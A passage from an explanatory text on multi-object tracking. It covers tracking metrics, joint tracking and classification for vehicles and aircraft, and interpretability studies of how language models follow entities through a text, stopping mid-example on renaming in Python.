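For a given detection, TPA counts the positions with the same object and the same track number. FNA counts the object's other positions, where the tracker missed it or gave it another number. FPA counts the positions where the same track number appears on something else. Splits raise FNA and merge errors raise FPA. HOTA is more useful than a count of switches for telling these errors apart, because researchers can report their effects separately as association recall and association precision.

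When a tracker handles many classes, evaluators usually sort its output by predicted class and score each class separately, which causes trouble when a label is wrong. In an example from Li and colleagues, a tracker that follows a vehicle perfectly but gets its class slightly wrong scores 0 on MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA. A tracker that names the vehicle correctly but fails to link its detections scores 33 on MOTA and IDF1 and 44 on HOTA. The first tracker's output would be far more useful for avoiding a collision.

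They proposed *Track Every Thing Accuracy* (TETA) to separate these abilities:

TETA = (LocA + AssocA + ClsA) ÷ 3

LocA scores the boxes, AssocA scores identity as HOTA's AssA does, and ClsA scores the labels. TETA groups detections by how close they are to a true object instead of by their predicted class, so it can assess an object's path even when the label is wrong.

The next table shows the four scores for one car that is visible for 100 frames, with perfect boxes in every case. MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA are computed for the class "car", with each detection sorted by its predicted label.

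| Tracker's output | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | TETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label always right, new number from frame 51 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Label always wrong, one number throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Label wrong for 10 frames, different number during those frames | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Label wrong for 10 frames, one number throughout | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the tracker splits the car's history in half, but MOTA falls by only 0.01. IDF1 reflects the split much more clearly.

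The last two rows matter most for relabelling. One tracker loses the car's history when the label changes and the other keeps it, but MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA give them the same scores. These metrics sort results by class before scoring, which removes the ten "bus" detections from the car's results. The split is therefore counted as ten missed detections, with no identity switch. Only TETA scores the two trackers differently, with an AssocA of 0.82 for the one that split the car and 1 for the other. TETA averages AssocA with its two other parts, which reduces the difference to 0.06, so it is better to read the three parts separately, as Li and colleagues recommend.

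Scoring by class also makes it harder to find a tracker's weakest part. When Fischer and colleagues gave QDTrack perfect detections on BDD100K, its average IDF1 across classes rose from 50.8 to 88.8. Linking QDTrack's own detections perfectly raised the score only to 55.1. The smaller gain suggests that linking was a minor problem, although perfect linking could not correct wrong labels and the score still sorted detections by class. Perfect detections corrected wrong labels, missed objects and false alarms all at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

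A score can reward a tracker for splitting one object into several tracks. TAO's original score hardly penalised extra tracks, so a tracker could improve its result by copying one track several times under different labels. Li and colleagues did this in a video where a tracker had called a deer a goat. The original score rose from 0 to 62.9, although the tracker was no better at recognising the deer. TETA, another tracking score, fell from 47.6 to 13.8 because it counted the copies as false detections.

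### Tracking many and unknown kinds of object

Since 2022, researchers have moved on to *open-vocabulary* tracking, in which the system must find, follow and name objects from classes it never saw in training. In *COVTrack++*, Qian, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a TETA of 35.4 out of 100 for these new classes on TAO's validation videos and 30.5 on its test videos. Their 2025 version scored 34.3 and 28.9.

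COVTrack++ links detections using appearance, motion and the meaning of the predicted class, giving less weight to whichever seems unreliable at the time. Class is often a strong clue for familiar objects but a weak one for new ones, and motion is less useful when the camera shakes. It also uses established tracks to recover detections whose confidence has briefly dropped, much as *SimpleTrack* did with fixed rules.

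Part of the difficulty was that people had labelled only one frame in 30 of TAO's training videos, so a network could not learn how an object moves or changes in between. Qian and colleagues filled in the missing positions by hand, making the labels 26 times as dense.

Other trackers don't use a separate cost matrix. Bashar and colleagues describe designs based on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In these designs, the network passes a numerical representation of each tracked object from frame to frame and learns to find the same object again as part of detection. Such a tracker has no explicit rule against linking detections with different class labels, but it could still learn to rely too heavily on class.

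A self-driving car may need to follow an object that it cannot classify. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting about 670 different 3D models into real driving videos from five cameras. All the models belonged to classes outside the system's list, so the correct label for each was "unknown". The test measured association separately from class, so a tracker could get credit for following an object that it had mislabelled.

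With the front camera alone, trackers that relied on appearance did better on unknown objects than one that relied mainly on motion. The best association score for these objects was 22.9 out of 100, from an appearance-based tracker. The motion-based tracker scored 16.6 with the same method for finding objects. Across all five cameras, the best association score was 25.5 for unknown objects and 11.4 for known ones.

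Better labels would not solve the whole problem. When Mohan and colleagues gave one tracker the exact outline and correct class of every object in the five-camera test, its association score rose to only 43.5 for known objects and 61.6 for unknown ones. The score was probably higher for unknown objects because the inserted objects never moved, while many of the known objects were traffic, rather than because unfamiliar things are easier to follow.

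Splits are also common when the label never changes. SAM 3, a model from Meta, finds and follows everything in a video that fits a phrase from the user. In *Consistent Identity Association for Open-Vocabulary Counting in Videos*, Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) gave it a video of seven dancers and the word "dancer". By the end, SAM 3 had reported 14 identities because it kept assigning new ones as dancers overlapped or returned to view.

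The proposed remedy is an extra module that checks each new track before counting it. The module compares the track with active and recently stopped tracks, using appearance, position, motion and timing but no class names, then classifies it as a new object, a returning one or a duplicate. With the module, the count in the same video fell to eight. Across 25 dance videos, the module cut identity switches from 1,715 to 1,032 and the average counting error from 4.9 dancers to 1.4. SAM 3 alone still had a slightly higher IDF1, 80.7 against 78.9.

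A correct count can hide errors that cancel out. If a tracker misses two dancers and counts two others twice, it still reports the right total. Owusu and Sheshappanavar therefore also add up missed objects, duplicates and false tracks so that they can't offset each other. On videos of animals, their system's count was wrong by 7.2 animals on average, but by this fuller measure it made 15.7 errors per video. In one video of 37 penguins, the system counted 36, which could mean that it merged two penguins, missed one, or made several errors that almost cancelled out.

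## Keeping one motion history while the class is uncertain

A tracker that ignores labels when it links detections may still need them to predict where an object will go. A pedestrian can step sideways, while a car has to roll forwards to turn. If the software predicts from a single label, every correction can change the prediction abruptly. In the Tempe crash, the software also stopped using the object's earlier motion in its predictions each time it corrected the label.

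In *joint tracking and classification*, the tracker gives each possible class a probability and follows the object with a separate motion model for each class, instead of choosing one label. Angelova and Mihaylova (2006), in *Joint Target Tracking and Classification with Particle Filtering and Mixture Kalman Filtering*, credit Challa and Pulford with introducing the idea in 2001 for radar combined with receivers that pick up a target's own transmissions.

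### A probability for each class

The method splits the problem into two parts:

p(x, c | z) = p(x | c, z) × p(c | z)

Here x is the object's position and velocity, c is its class, z is everything measured so far, and the bar means "given". The first factor on the right describes where the object is and how it is moving if its class is c. The second is the probability that its class is c. The equation is exact, and any approximation comes from how software computes the two factors.

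The tracker runs one filter per class, often a Kalman filter. When a new measurement y arrives, it takes three steps:

1. **Predict the motion.** Each filter moves its estimate forward from the previous state x′: p(x | c, z) = ∫ p(x | x′, c) p(x′ | c, z) dx′. The term p(x | x′, c) is the motion model for class c, and the integral adds up the contributions of all possible previous states.
2. **Correct the motion.** Each filter compares its prediction with the measurement: p(x | c, y, z) = p(y | x, c) p(x | c, z) ÷ L(c). The term p(y | x, c) is the probability of that measurement for an object of class c in state x. L(c) is the total of the numerator over all states.
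3. **Update the class.** The tracker reweights the classes: p(c | y, z) = L(c) p(c | z) ÷ Σ L(b) p(b | z), where the sum runs over every class b.

L(c) measures how well the filter for class c predicted the new measurement, so movement alone can change the class probabilities. If something moves sideways without turning, the pedestrian filter predicts it better than the car filter, and "pedestrian" becomes more probable. If the measurement also includes a label from a classifier, the tracker multiplies L(c) by the probability of that label given class c.

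The tracker can report one position by averaging the filters' estimates, weighted by the class probabilities. All the filters have followed the object from the start, so the tracker keeps the object's motion history when those probabilities change.

### Five labels for one object

Suppose something is moving towards a car's lane at 1.5 m/s, and every half second a classifier labels it as a vehicle, bicycle or other. The classifier is right 60% of the time and picks each wrong class 20% of the time, so each label triples the weight of the class it names relative to the other two.

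The three classes start with equal probabilities. For simplicity, the measured positions are exact and fit all three motion models equally well, and the classifier's errors are independent.

| Time | Label | Vehicle | Other | Bicycle | Distance from lane | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | vehicle | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6.00 m | – |
| 0.5 s | other | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 5.25 m | 1.5 m/s |
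| 1 s | vehicle | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 4.50 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | bicycle | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.75 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 s | bicycle | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 3.00 m | 1.5 m/s |

The final probabilities are 3/7 for vehicle, 3/7 for bicycle and 1/7 for other. The five labels have a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00288 for vehicle, the same for bicycle, and 0.00096 for other. Dividing each by their sum, 0.00672, gives the final probabilities.

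The tracker still can't classify the object as a vehicle or a bicycle, but it has recorded two seconds of steady movement and can predict that the object will reach the lane in another two seconds. A tracker that dropped earlier positions at every label change could not have estimated the object's speed until the last observation, when the same label first appeared twice in a row.

### Acting before the class is settled

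The planner, the software that decides how the car should move, needs the probability that the object will enter the lane. It can calculate this for each class and take the weighted average:

P(enters) = Σ P(enters | c) × p(c | z)

If the motion models give 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.8 for other and 0.9 for a bicycle, the average is 0.8. Even the lowest value would justify slowing down, so the planner can act while the class is uncertain.

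Averaging the models' predictions cannot help if every model is wrong. Suppose, with assumptions like those of the Tempe software, that the vehicle and bicycle models predict travel along the road and each give a 0.05 chance of entering the lane, while the model for "other" predicts that the object will stay still and gives a chance of 0. The average is then about 0.04, and no sequence of labels can raise it above 0.05. At least one model has to allow for crossing, or the models have to give more weight to the observed movement.

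Averaging predicted paths can also give the planner a path that no model predicted. If one model predicts a left turn and another a right turn, the average goes straight ahead. *All Weather Perception* (Radecki, Campbell and Matzen, 2016) describes a similar problem with a camera system that often confused the front of a car with the back. A single estimate covering both directions would have been vague enough to make the car's position and speed uncertain too.

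Their tracker instead estimates the line along which the car points and separately counts the detections facing each way. If the count shows that the tracker had the heading backwards, the tracker turns it by 180 degrees and reverses the sign of the speed. The estimated movement over the ground stays the same, so the correction preserves the car's motion history. This works as long as the camera system gets the direction right more than half the time.

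### How much movement reveals about class

Angelova and Mihaylova tested joint tracking on simulated aircraft, using only radar measurements of position. Their tracker considered two classes, commercial and military, each with a starting probability of 0.5. Commercial aircraft flew at 100 to 300 m/s and manoeuvred at up to 2g, twice the acceleration of gravity. Military aircraft flew at 150 to 650 m/s and manoeuvred at up to 5g. The radar took a measurement every five seconds, with typical errors of 100 m in distance and 0.15 degrees in direction. The results covered 100 runs.

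In one test, a military aircraft made two gentle turns at 200 m/s and then accelerated to 500 m/s over three radar scans. A tracker that used only each class's acceleration limits classified it as commercial. When the tracker also used speed limits, its class probabilities shifted to favor military after the aircraft passed 300 m/s. The tracker did not have to start again because its military filter had been following the aircraft all along.

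In a harder test, the aircraft flew at 245 m/s and made a very short 5g turn followed by a 4g turn. One version of the tracker chose the wrong class in more than half of the 100 runs. Waiting for two more scans before judging each manoeuvre raised the probability assigned to the correct description of the 4g turn from 0.35 to 0.88. But it delayed each judgement by ten seconds and made the calculation take about three times as long.

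Radecki and colleagues tried a similar approach on road users. They simulated 50-second tracks of pedestrians and cyclists, with one position per second, and classified each track by which motion model fit it better. They correctly classified all of the cyclists and 79% of the pedestrians. The conditions were favourable because they used the same equations to generate and classify the tracks.

With real GPS recordings and four possible classes, the method correctly classified 100% of the pedestrian tracks, 99% of the car and bus tracks, and 50% of the cyclist tracks. The cyclists had stopped and started more often, and most of the misclassified cyclist tracks were labelled as pedestrians. Each classification used 50 positions recorded a second apart, which takes far longer than a car has in an emergency. Over a second or two, an object's movement is probably more useful for predicting its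 path than for identifying its class.

### Repeated errors and lost classes

In the worked example, each label counted as independent evidence, but a reflection or an unusual viewing angle can make a classifier mislabel an object for many frames. Ten "vehicle" labels in a row would give odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of a vehicle over a bicycle. If one reflection caused all ten, they should count for little more than a single label, which would give odds of 3 to 1. The exaggerated confidence also lasts, since it would take ten "bicycle" labels to bring the odds back to even.

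Developers can reduce the effect of each label when errors tend to repeat. For example, raising each label's probability to the power of 1/10 makes ten identical labels count as one. The right power depends on how strongly the errors are related, which developers have to estimate from data.

Rounding can also remove a class from consideration. Radecki and colleagues warn that a computer can round a very small probability down to zero. Any later evidence for that class is then multiplied by zero and has no effect. They prevented this by limiting every probability to a range from slightly above zero to slightly below one.

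*Joint Tracking of Manoeuvring Targets and Classification of Their Manoeuvrability* (Maskell, 2004) describes a related failure in particle filters, which represent the possibilities with a limited set of weighted samples. If a class fits the measurements badly for a while, all its samples can disappear, and the tracker cannot recover the class later. To avoid this, the tracker has to keep calculating the probability of every class, even when one seems almost certain.

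Maskell also explains why errors are a bigger problem in classification than in tracking. An old error in an object's position matters less and less as the object moves. If the model assumes that the class never changes, old errors in the class probabilities don't fade, so they accumulate.

### When the class really changes

A fixed class suits aircraft, since a cargo plane does not turn into a fighter. A cyclist, however, can get off and walk, and the evidence gathered while they were riding then points to the wrong class. The tracker can allow for this with *class transition probabilities*, which it applies before each new measurement:

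new p(c) = Σ T(b, c) × p(b)

T(b, c) is the probability that an object of class b has become class c since the last measurement.

Suppose the only possible classes are cyclist and pedestrian, and each label still triples the weight of the class it names. The tracker starts with equal probabilities and receives ten "cyclist" labels. The person then dismounts, and the labels change to "pedestrian". If the tracker assumes the class never changes, it needs 11 of these labels before "pedestrian" becomes the more likely class. If it assumes a 1% chance of a change in either direction at each step, it needs four, with the probability of "pedestrian" rising to 4%, 14%, 35% and then 62%.

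Wrong labels also affect the tracker more. One mistaken "pedestrian" label after the ten "cyclist" labels would raise the probability of "pedestrian" to 4%, compared with 0.005% if the class were fixed. The transition probability must match how often labels arrive. At ten labels per second, a 1% transition probability would imply that cyclists dismount about every ten seconds.

Some apparent class changes involve a new object. Radecki and colleagues point out that when people get out of a car, the car keeps its class and new objects enter the scene. Likewise, if a cyclist leaves the bicycle against a wall, the tracker needs a second track, and changing the class of the existing track does not create one.

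Another option is to keep the class fixed but give it several *modes* of movement. "Person with a bicycle" could be a class with riding and walking as its modes. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-sensor joint target detection, tracking and classification via Bernoulli filter*, use this structure, which adds a third factor:

p(x, m, c | z) = p(x | m, c, z) × p(m | c, z) × p(c | z)

Here m is the mode. The tracker updates each factor with every measurement, and the object can change mode while its class stays the same.

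The test used 100 simulated runs with 20 distance sensors and three possible classes. The target first moved in a straight line, which all three classes could do. The tracker favoured a class that could only move straight, because that class gave straight movement the highest probability. When the target turned, the tracker switched to the correct class.

The switch still disrupted one version of the tracker, in which each sensor combined its estimates with those of its neighbours. The tracking error rose for a few seconds, and the tracker's estimated probability that the target existed fell. A version that sent all the measurements to one computer was steadier. Maintaining several possible classes therefore does not guarantee a smooth track.

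Tracking engineers already had the interacting multiple model filter for objects that switch between types of movement. It runs several motion models in parallel and uses transition probabilities to share information between them. Mei, Shan and Wang argued in *Comments on "Joint target tracking and classification using radar and ESM sensors"* (2004) that Challa and Pulford's filter had no theoretical advantage over the interacting multiple model filter. A developer who wants to preserve motion history could use either.

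### Wrong associations and computing costs

Joint tracking cannot protect an object's history if the tracker links the wrong detections. Radecki and colleagues make this dependence explicit by including the associations in the calculation:

p(a, x, c | z) = p(a | z) × p(x | a, z) × p(c | a, x, z)

The variable a is the tracker's assignment of detections to objects. The motion and class estimates both depend on it. If the tracker mixes up two kayaks behind a barge, the class probabilities may not reveal the error, because both objects have the same class.

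Their tracker scores a possible match by adding up how well the detection fits under each class, weighted by the class probabilities. A detection can therefore continue a track even if it doesn't match the track's most probable class. The tracker also keeps several complete versions of the scene, each matching detections to tracks differently, so it can switch to a version that first seemed less likely if later evidence supports it.

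This flexibility requires more computation. With two classes and eight versions of the scene, each object needs 16 filters. On a drive through Cornell University's campus and a nearby neighbourhood, the tracker followed an average of 66 objects, which would require about 1,000 filters. The software ran eight versions in real time on a single desktop processor, but more classes would increase the load.

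Revising past positions adds computing time. In *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter*, Wei, Zhang and Yi (2021) simulated six planes and drones for 100 seconds. Each run took 8.7 seconds on a laptop when the tracker updated only the latest position, 9.2 seconds when it revised the last five, and 28.1 seconds when it revised the last 30. Accuracy improved less and less as the tracker revised more positions, so they recommended revising five.

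Developers can also simplify the classification. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system that estimates an object's dimensions and uses a lookup table to update the probabilities of six classes, including pedestrian, cyclist and car.

### Voting over a track's labels

An alternative that takes less computation is to use one motion model per object and choose its label as TETer does, by a vote across the whole track.

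In the five-label example, vehicle and bicycle tie with two votes each, as they did in the probability calculation. Each vote triples a class's weight, so the weights are 3² for vehicle, 3¹ for other and 3² for bicycle. When a classifier is equally accurate for every class and makes every possible error equally often, voting ranks the classes in the same order as the full calculation, but it does not show how certain the result is.

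Voting across frames can give a different answer from multiplying their probabilities when the classifier's confidence varies. Suppose a classifier can only choose between horse and deer. It gives horse a probability of 0.55 in each of two blurred frames and deer a probability of 0.95 in a clear one. Horse wins the vote two to one. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.015 for horse and 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.192 for deer, so deer is about 93% likely.

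In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on videos of wild animals. Their classifier often changed its label for the same animal, in one case briefly labelling a rabbit as a swan and a cat. They imitated motion-triggered cameras by taking bursts of four frames, one second apart, and used standard trackers to link the animals between frames. The table shows the share of correct labels with a simple tracker that links detections by the centres of their boxes.

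| Video collection | Each frame separately | Majority vote | Multiplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack | 45.2% | 48.8% | 51.4% |
| MammAlps | 77.2% | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| SA-FARI | 22.3% | 23.2% | 23.5% |

Voting gave about half to three-quarters of the improvement that multiplying probabilities gave. By another measure, weighted F1, voting did slightly better on SA-FARI (32.9 against 32.5). Linking the detections added about a millisecond to a process that already took 1.2 seconds. The scores measure whether labels were correct in individual frames, not how often a track's label still changed.

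Muthivhi and colleagues warn that combining probabilities can reinforce a classifier's bias against rare species. One reason is that the probabilities may already reflect how common each species was in the training data. If deer were ten times as common as horses, the probabilities for each frame may include a ten-to-one advantage for deer. Multiplying the probabilities from four frames counts that advantage four times, making it 10,000 to one. Developers can correct for this by dividing out the advantage in all but one frame.

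Both methods assume that the labels in a track belong to one animal, so a wrong link mixes evidence about two animals. Voting also responds slowly to a real change of class. If a cyclist rides for 100 frames and then walks, "cyclist" will keep its majority for almost another 100 frames unless the tracker counts only recent labels.

Voting preserves the motion history with little extra computation, but it does not give the tracker a separate motion model for each class. Running several models is most useful when their predictions would lead the planner to different decisions, for example when a pedestrian could stop before reaching the lane but a cyclist could not.

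## How language models follow entities through a text

A language model takes in a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Unlike an object tracker, it doesn't keep a record for each object that an engineer can open and read. If a story mentions a key on page 1 and a reader asks on page 30 where the key is, the model has to work out the answer from the words in between.

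Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, a process called *attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never the reverse. If a text says on page 3 that a key has moved, the activations for "key" on page 1 stay the same. To correctly answer a later question about where the key is, the model has to retrieve information about the move when it processes the question and give it more weight than the old location.

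A transformer has no separate places to store an entity's identifier, label and history, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how its activations keep track of them.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that several later experiments have used. A text lists the contents of some numbered boxes and then describes changes to those contents. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

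| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | cup | rope | bell, map |
| Put the lamp into Box 1. | cup | rope, lamp | bell, map |
| Remove the map from Box 2. | cup | rope, lamp | bell |
| Move the cup from Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | rope, lamp, cup | bell |

The full test has seven boxes, up to three objects in each, and 12 changes. Kim and Schuster ask about every box at the start and after each change, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per text.

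Kim and Schuster chose this artificial setting because an easier test had made models look more capable than they were. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas trained a classifier to read the contents of beakers from a model's activations, and it was correct about 75% of the time. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of those cases required no real tracking, because the beaker either still had its original contents or had ended up empty. In the remaining cases, the classifier was correct only 3.1% of the time.

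Most of the models that Kim and Schuster tested failed the box task. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's original contents. One version of GPT-3.5 did better, and after seven changes to the same box it still listed the contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. Kim and Schuster suggested that GPT-3.5's training on large amounts of computer code had helped, since programs constantly change the values of named variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to open models such as Llama 2.

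### How a model ties a fact to an entity

Before a model can follow changes, it must track which facts belong to which entity, which researchers call *binding*. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model that registered the two people and two countries without linking each person to a country could not infer which city Bob lives in.

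Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models use *binding IDs* to track which facts belong to which entity. In a text that links Alice to France and Bob to Thailand, the model adds one pattern of numbers to the activations for "Alice" and a matching pattern to those for "France". It adds a different pair of matching patterns for "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model selects the country whose pattern matches his.

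To test this, they altered the patterns inside LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, without changing the text. The unaltered model answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly. When they swapped the patterns on the two countries, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping those on the two names had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes made almost no difference.

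Within a single text, a binding ID works much like a track number. It indicates only which facts go together, not what the entity is.

To answer a question, the model also has to find the right pair again. Earlier studies, including two by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, found that models do this by position, for example by looking for the second pair in the text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that models combine position with two other methods.

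Their experiment used pairs of texts like these:

- **Text A:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Text B:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

Researchers ran a language model on one text, copied its activations from just before the answer, and inserted them at the same point while the model processed another text. The model's new answer to the second text depended on what the copied activations had pointed to in the first.

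| Method | What the activations from text B point to | Resulting answer on text A |
|---|---|---|
| Position | the second pair | jam |
| Wording (*lexical*) | the pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Direct reference (*reflexive*) | the word "pie" itself | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) on lists of up to 20 groups. Position worked well for groups near the start or end of the list, but in the middle it became vague and often pointed to a neighbouring group. For those middle groups, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which relied more on wording and direct reference. A formula that combined all three methods predicted the model's answers closely, with a similarity score of 0.95 out of 1. Position alone scored 0.44, less than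 the 0.50 for treating all the groups as equally likely.

A model can also hold information about an entity without using it. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." in the open model Qwen3-32B. They found that the activations for Bob's sentence also record that the previous person was tall. The model used this second copy to work out who came after Alice and whether two adjacent people had opposite traits. But when the researchers changed this copy and asked whether anyone in the list was tall, the answer hardly changed, because the model used only the activations for Alice's sentence. This resembles a reset, but it did no harm here because the model still had the same fact in those activations.

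Many language models make mistakes when one word applies to two people at once. The sentences "Ann paints and Ben sells chairs. Ben paints and Ann sells tables." imply that Ben paints tables, but many models get such questions wrong. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and larger open models often failed too. Most models were almost perfect when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded even with the shared word, so newer models may bind facts in ways that the earlier experiments did not capture.

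### Gathering the facts when the question comes

Binding experiments generally use facts that don't change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to the box task to find out what happens inside a model when objects move. They studied Gemma 2 2B, CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had to complete the text without writing out any reasoning first.

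The model might update a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or it might collect the facts about one box only when the question names that box. To decide between these explanations, Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict particular facts from the model's activations. They applied the probes at the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the", the last word before the answer.

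- **Whole-world probes** tried to read which box each object was in, or that it was in none. For objects that the text mentioned, their accuracy in CodeLlama stayed below 0.3, where guessing would give about 0.12.
- **Queried-box probes** tried to read whether each object was in the box that the question named. Their accuracy came close to 0.9, where guessing would give about 0.5.

The model therefore represented the contents of the queried box but apparently did not fully represent the contents of the others. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the activations could encode the missing facts in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to read. Tang and colleagues also found no updated box contents when they searched the sentences that describe each change.

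Once the model reached the question, it appeared to combine the opening description and all the changes at the same time. The probes found no sign that it worked through the changes in order, with early layers representing the box's earlier contents and later layers its final contents.

This is like a hospital where nobody updates the patient's chart, so a doctor has to read all the notes at once whenever someone asks a question. The method gives correct answers as long as the doctor can tell which notes cancel which.

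### A removal mark that covers too much

When an object is added to a box, the model binds the two much as it does in the opening description. Removing an object works differently, because the model has to avoid producing a word that the text has linked to the box.

Tang and colleagues found that the model attaches a "removed" mark to the object, which makes the model less likely to name it later. They first compared the score that the model gave each object with and without a sentence in which an object was removed. The sentence lowered the removed object's score relative to the others, even when the question was about a different box.

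Probes could read the mark at both the object's name and the box number. When the researchers erased it at the object's name, the object returned to the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The mark that affected the answer was therefore attached to "map" in general rather than to "map in Box 2". The mark at the box number, which could have supported a more accurate method, also faded as the list of changes grew longer.

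The original box task could not reveal this fault because each object's name appears only once in the opening description. A model that suppresses "map" everywhere after one removal therefore still gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues used their finding to predict three situations in which such a model would answer wrongly, and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

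| Situation | Example | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removal names the wrong box | The cup is in Box 3. Remove the cup from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects share a name | There is a cup in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the cup from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the cup from Box 1. Put the cup in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

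When two objects share a name, the model makes a merge error and applies one cup's removal to the other. The texts that name the wrong box are weaker evidence of a fault, since a human reader might also decide that the writer made a mistake and meant the cup in Box 3.

Erasing the mark repaired many of the failures. When the text had named the wrong box for a removal, the object reappeared in 66% of the texts where CodeLlama had failed and 59% of those where Llama had. When two objects shared a name, the rates were 73% for CodeLlama and 74% for Llama. For objects that were removed and later returned, the repair worked in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two changes right. Llama's rate for these objects was 50%, but it failed so rarely that this figure is based on only a few texts. The repairs confirm the explanation, but the method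 is not yet a practical remedy because the researchers had to know in advance which word carried the misleading mark.

The larger model did better in every situation and almost always handled returning objects correctly. Written reasoning could help further. Tang and colleagues suggest it breaks the problem into shorter stretches, so the model has fewer changes to combine at once.

### Stories in which models outperform people

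Other evidence suggests that language models are much more capable. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) replaced the boxes with short stories about someone tidying a room. A typical story might say that Nora put a ring in the drawer, noticed a stamp there, moved the ring to a tin and then moved the stamp to a bag. The question is where the ring is.

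Forty-eight people answered 75.3% of the questions correctly when they had to type the location and 79.3% when they chose between two options. Accuracy on typed answers fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving among three places. Two models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to 100% throughout.

Much smaller models also did well when the researchers only checked whether a model gave a correct continuation of the story a higher probability than an incorrect one. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5%, barely above chance, at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter model already matched the human participants.

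The stories show that models can beat people's memory for a short text, but not that models understand it better. Participants had at most 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, while a transformer can attend to every word of the text as it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the description, and they had no trouble with the boxes themselves when they could reread it.

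The results are also compatible with those of Tang and colleagues. In the stories, each object has its own name, and the question is where that object is. In the published examples, a reader can always answer by finding where the object was last moved or placed. A model could follow this rule perfectly and still confuse two cups or fail to list everything in a box.

Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects with made-up words such as "rint" and unlikely things such as a volcano. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original, so an unfamiliar name made little difference as long as the story kept using it.

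### When a name changes partway through

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes two sources of difficulty in following entities through real texts. Writers often use different names for one entity, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for the same team. A model that treats these as separate entities makes a split error. One name can also refer to different entities, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and a model that treats them as the same entity makes a merge error.

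Suppose a long report says on page 3 that a company called Norvale owes a bank $2 million. On page 40 it says that Norvale has changed its name to Kestrel, and from then on it uses only the new name. A reader asks a language model how much Kestrel owes. Searching for the words in the question leads to sentences about Kestrel, none of which mentions the debt. The model has to use the sentence on page 40 to connect Kestrel to Norvale, and then find the debt on page 3. That sentence links the old name to the new one, as a "moved" block does in Terraform.

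A model that gathers facts only when asked a question, as the models in the box experiments appeared to do, has to make this connection then. It would not have moved the debt to a record under the new name when it read page 40. This is an inference from the box experiments, in which Tang and colleagues did not rename anything.

A variant of the original box task comes closer to a real change of description. Kim and Schuster wrote texts that introduce, for example, a big brain and a small brain, and later refer only to "the brain" in a box that contains just one of them. The reader has to know what is in the box to tell which brain is meant. GPT-3.5 did better than chance, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of changes grew.

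They also trained a smaller model, T5, on each version of the task. It became almost perfect at the ordinary version and slightly worse at the ambiguous one, where nearly all its mistakes involved sentences that depended on context. The model could follow the changes, so its remaining difficulty was working out which object a shortened description referred to. The description only lost an adjective, though, which is a much smaller change than a new name.

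Computer programs allow a more drastic test. In the programming language Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. One line can exchange the two names:

```
len, print = print, len
```

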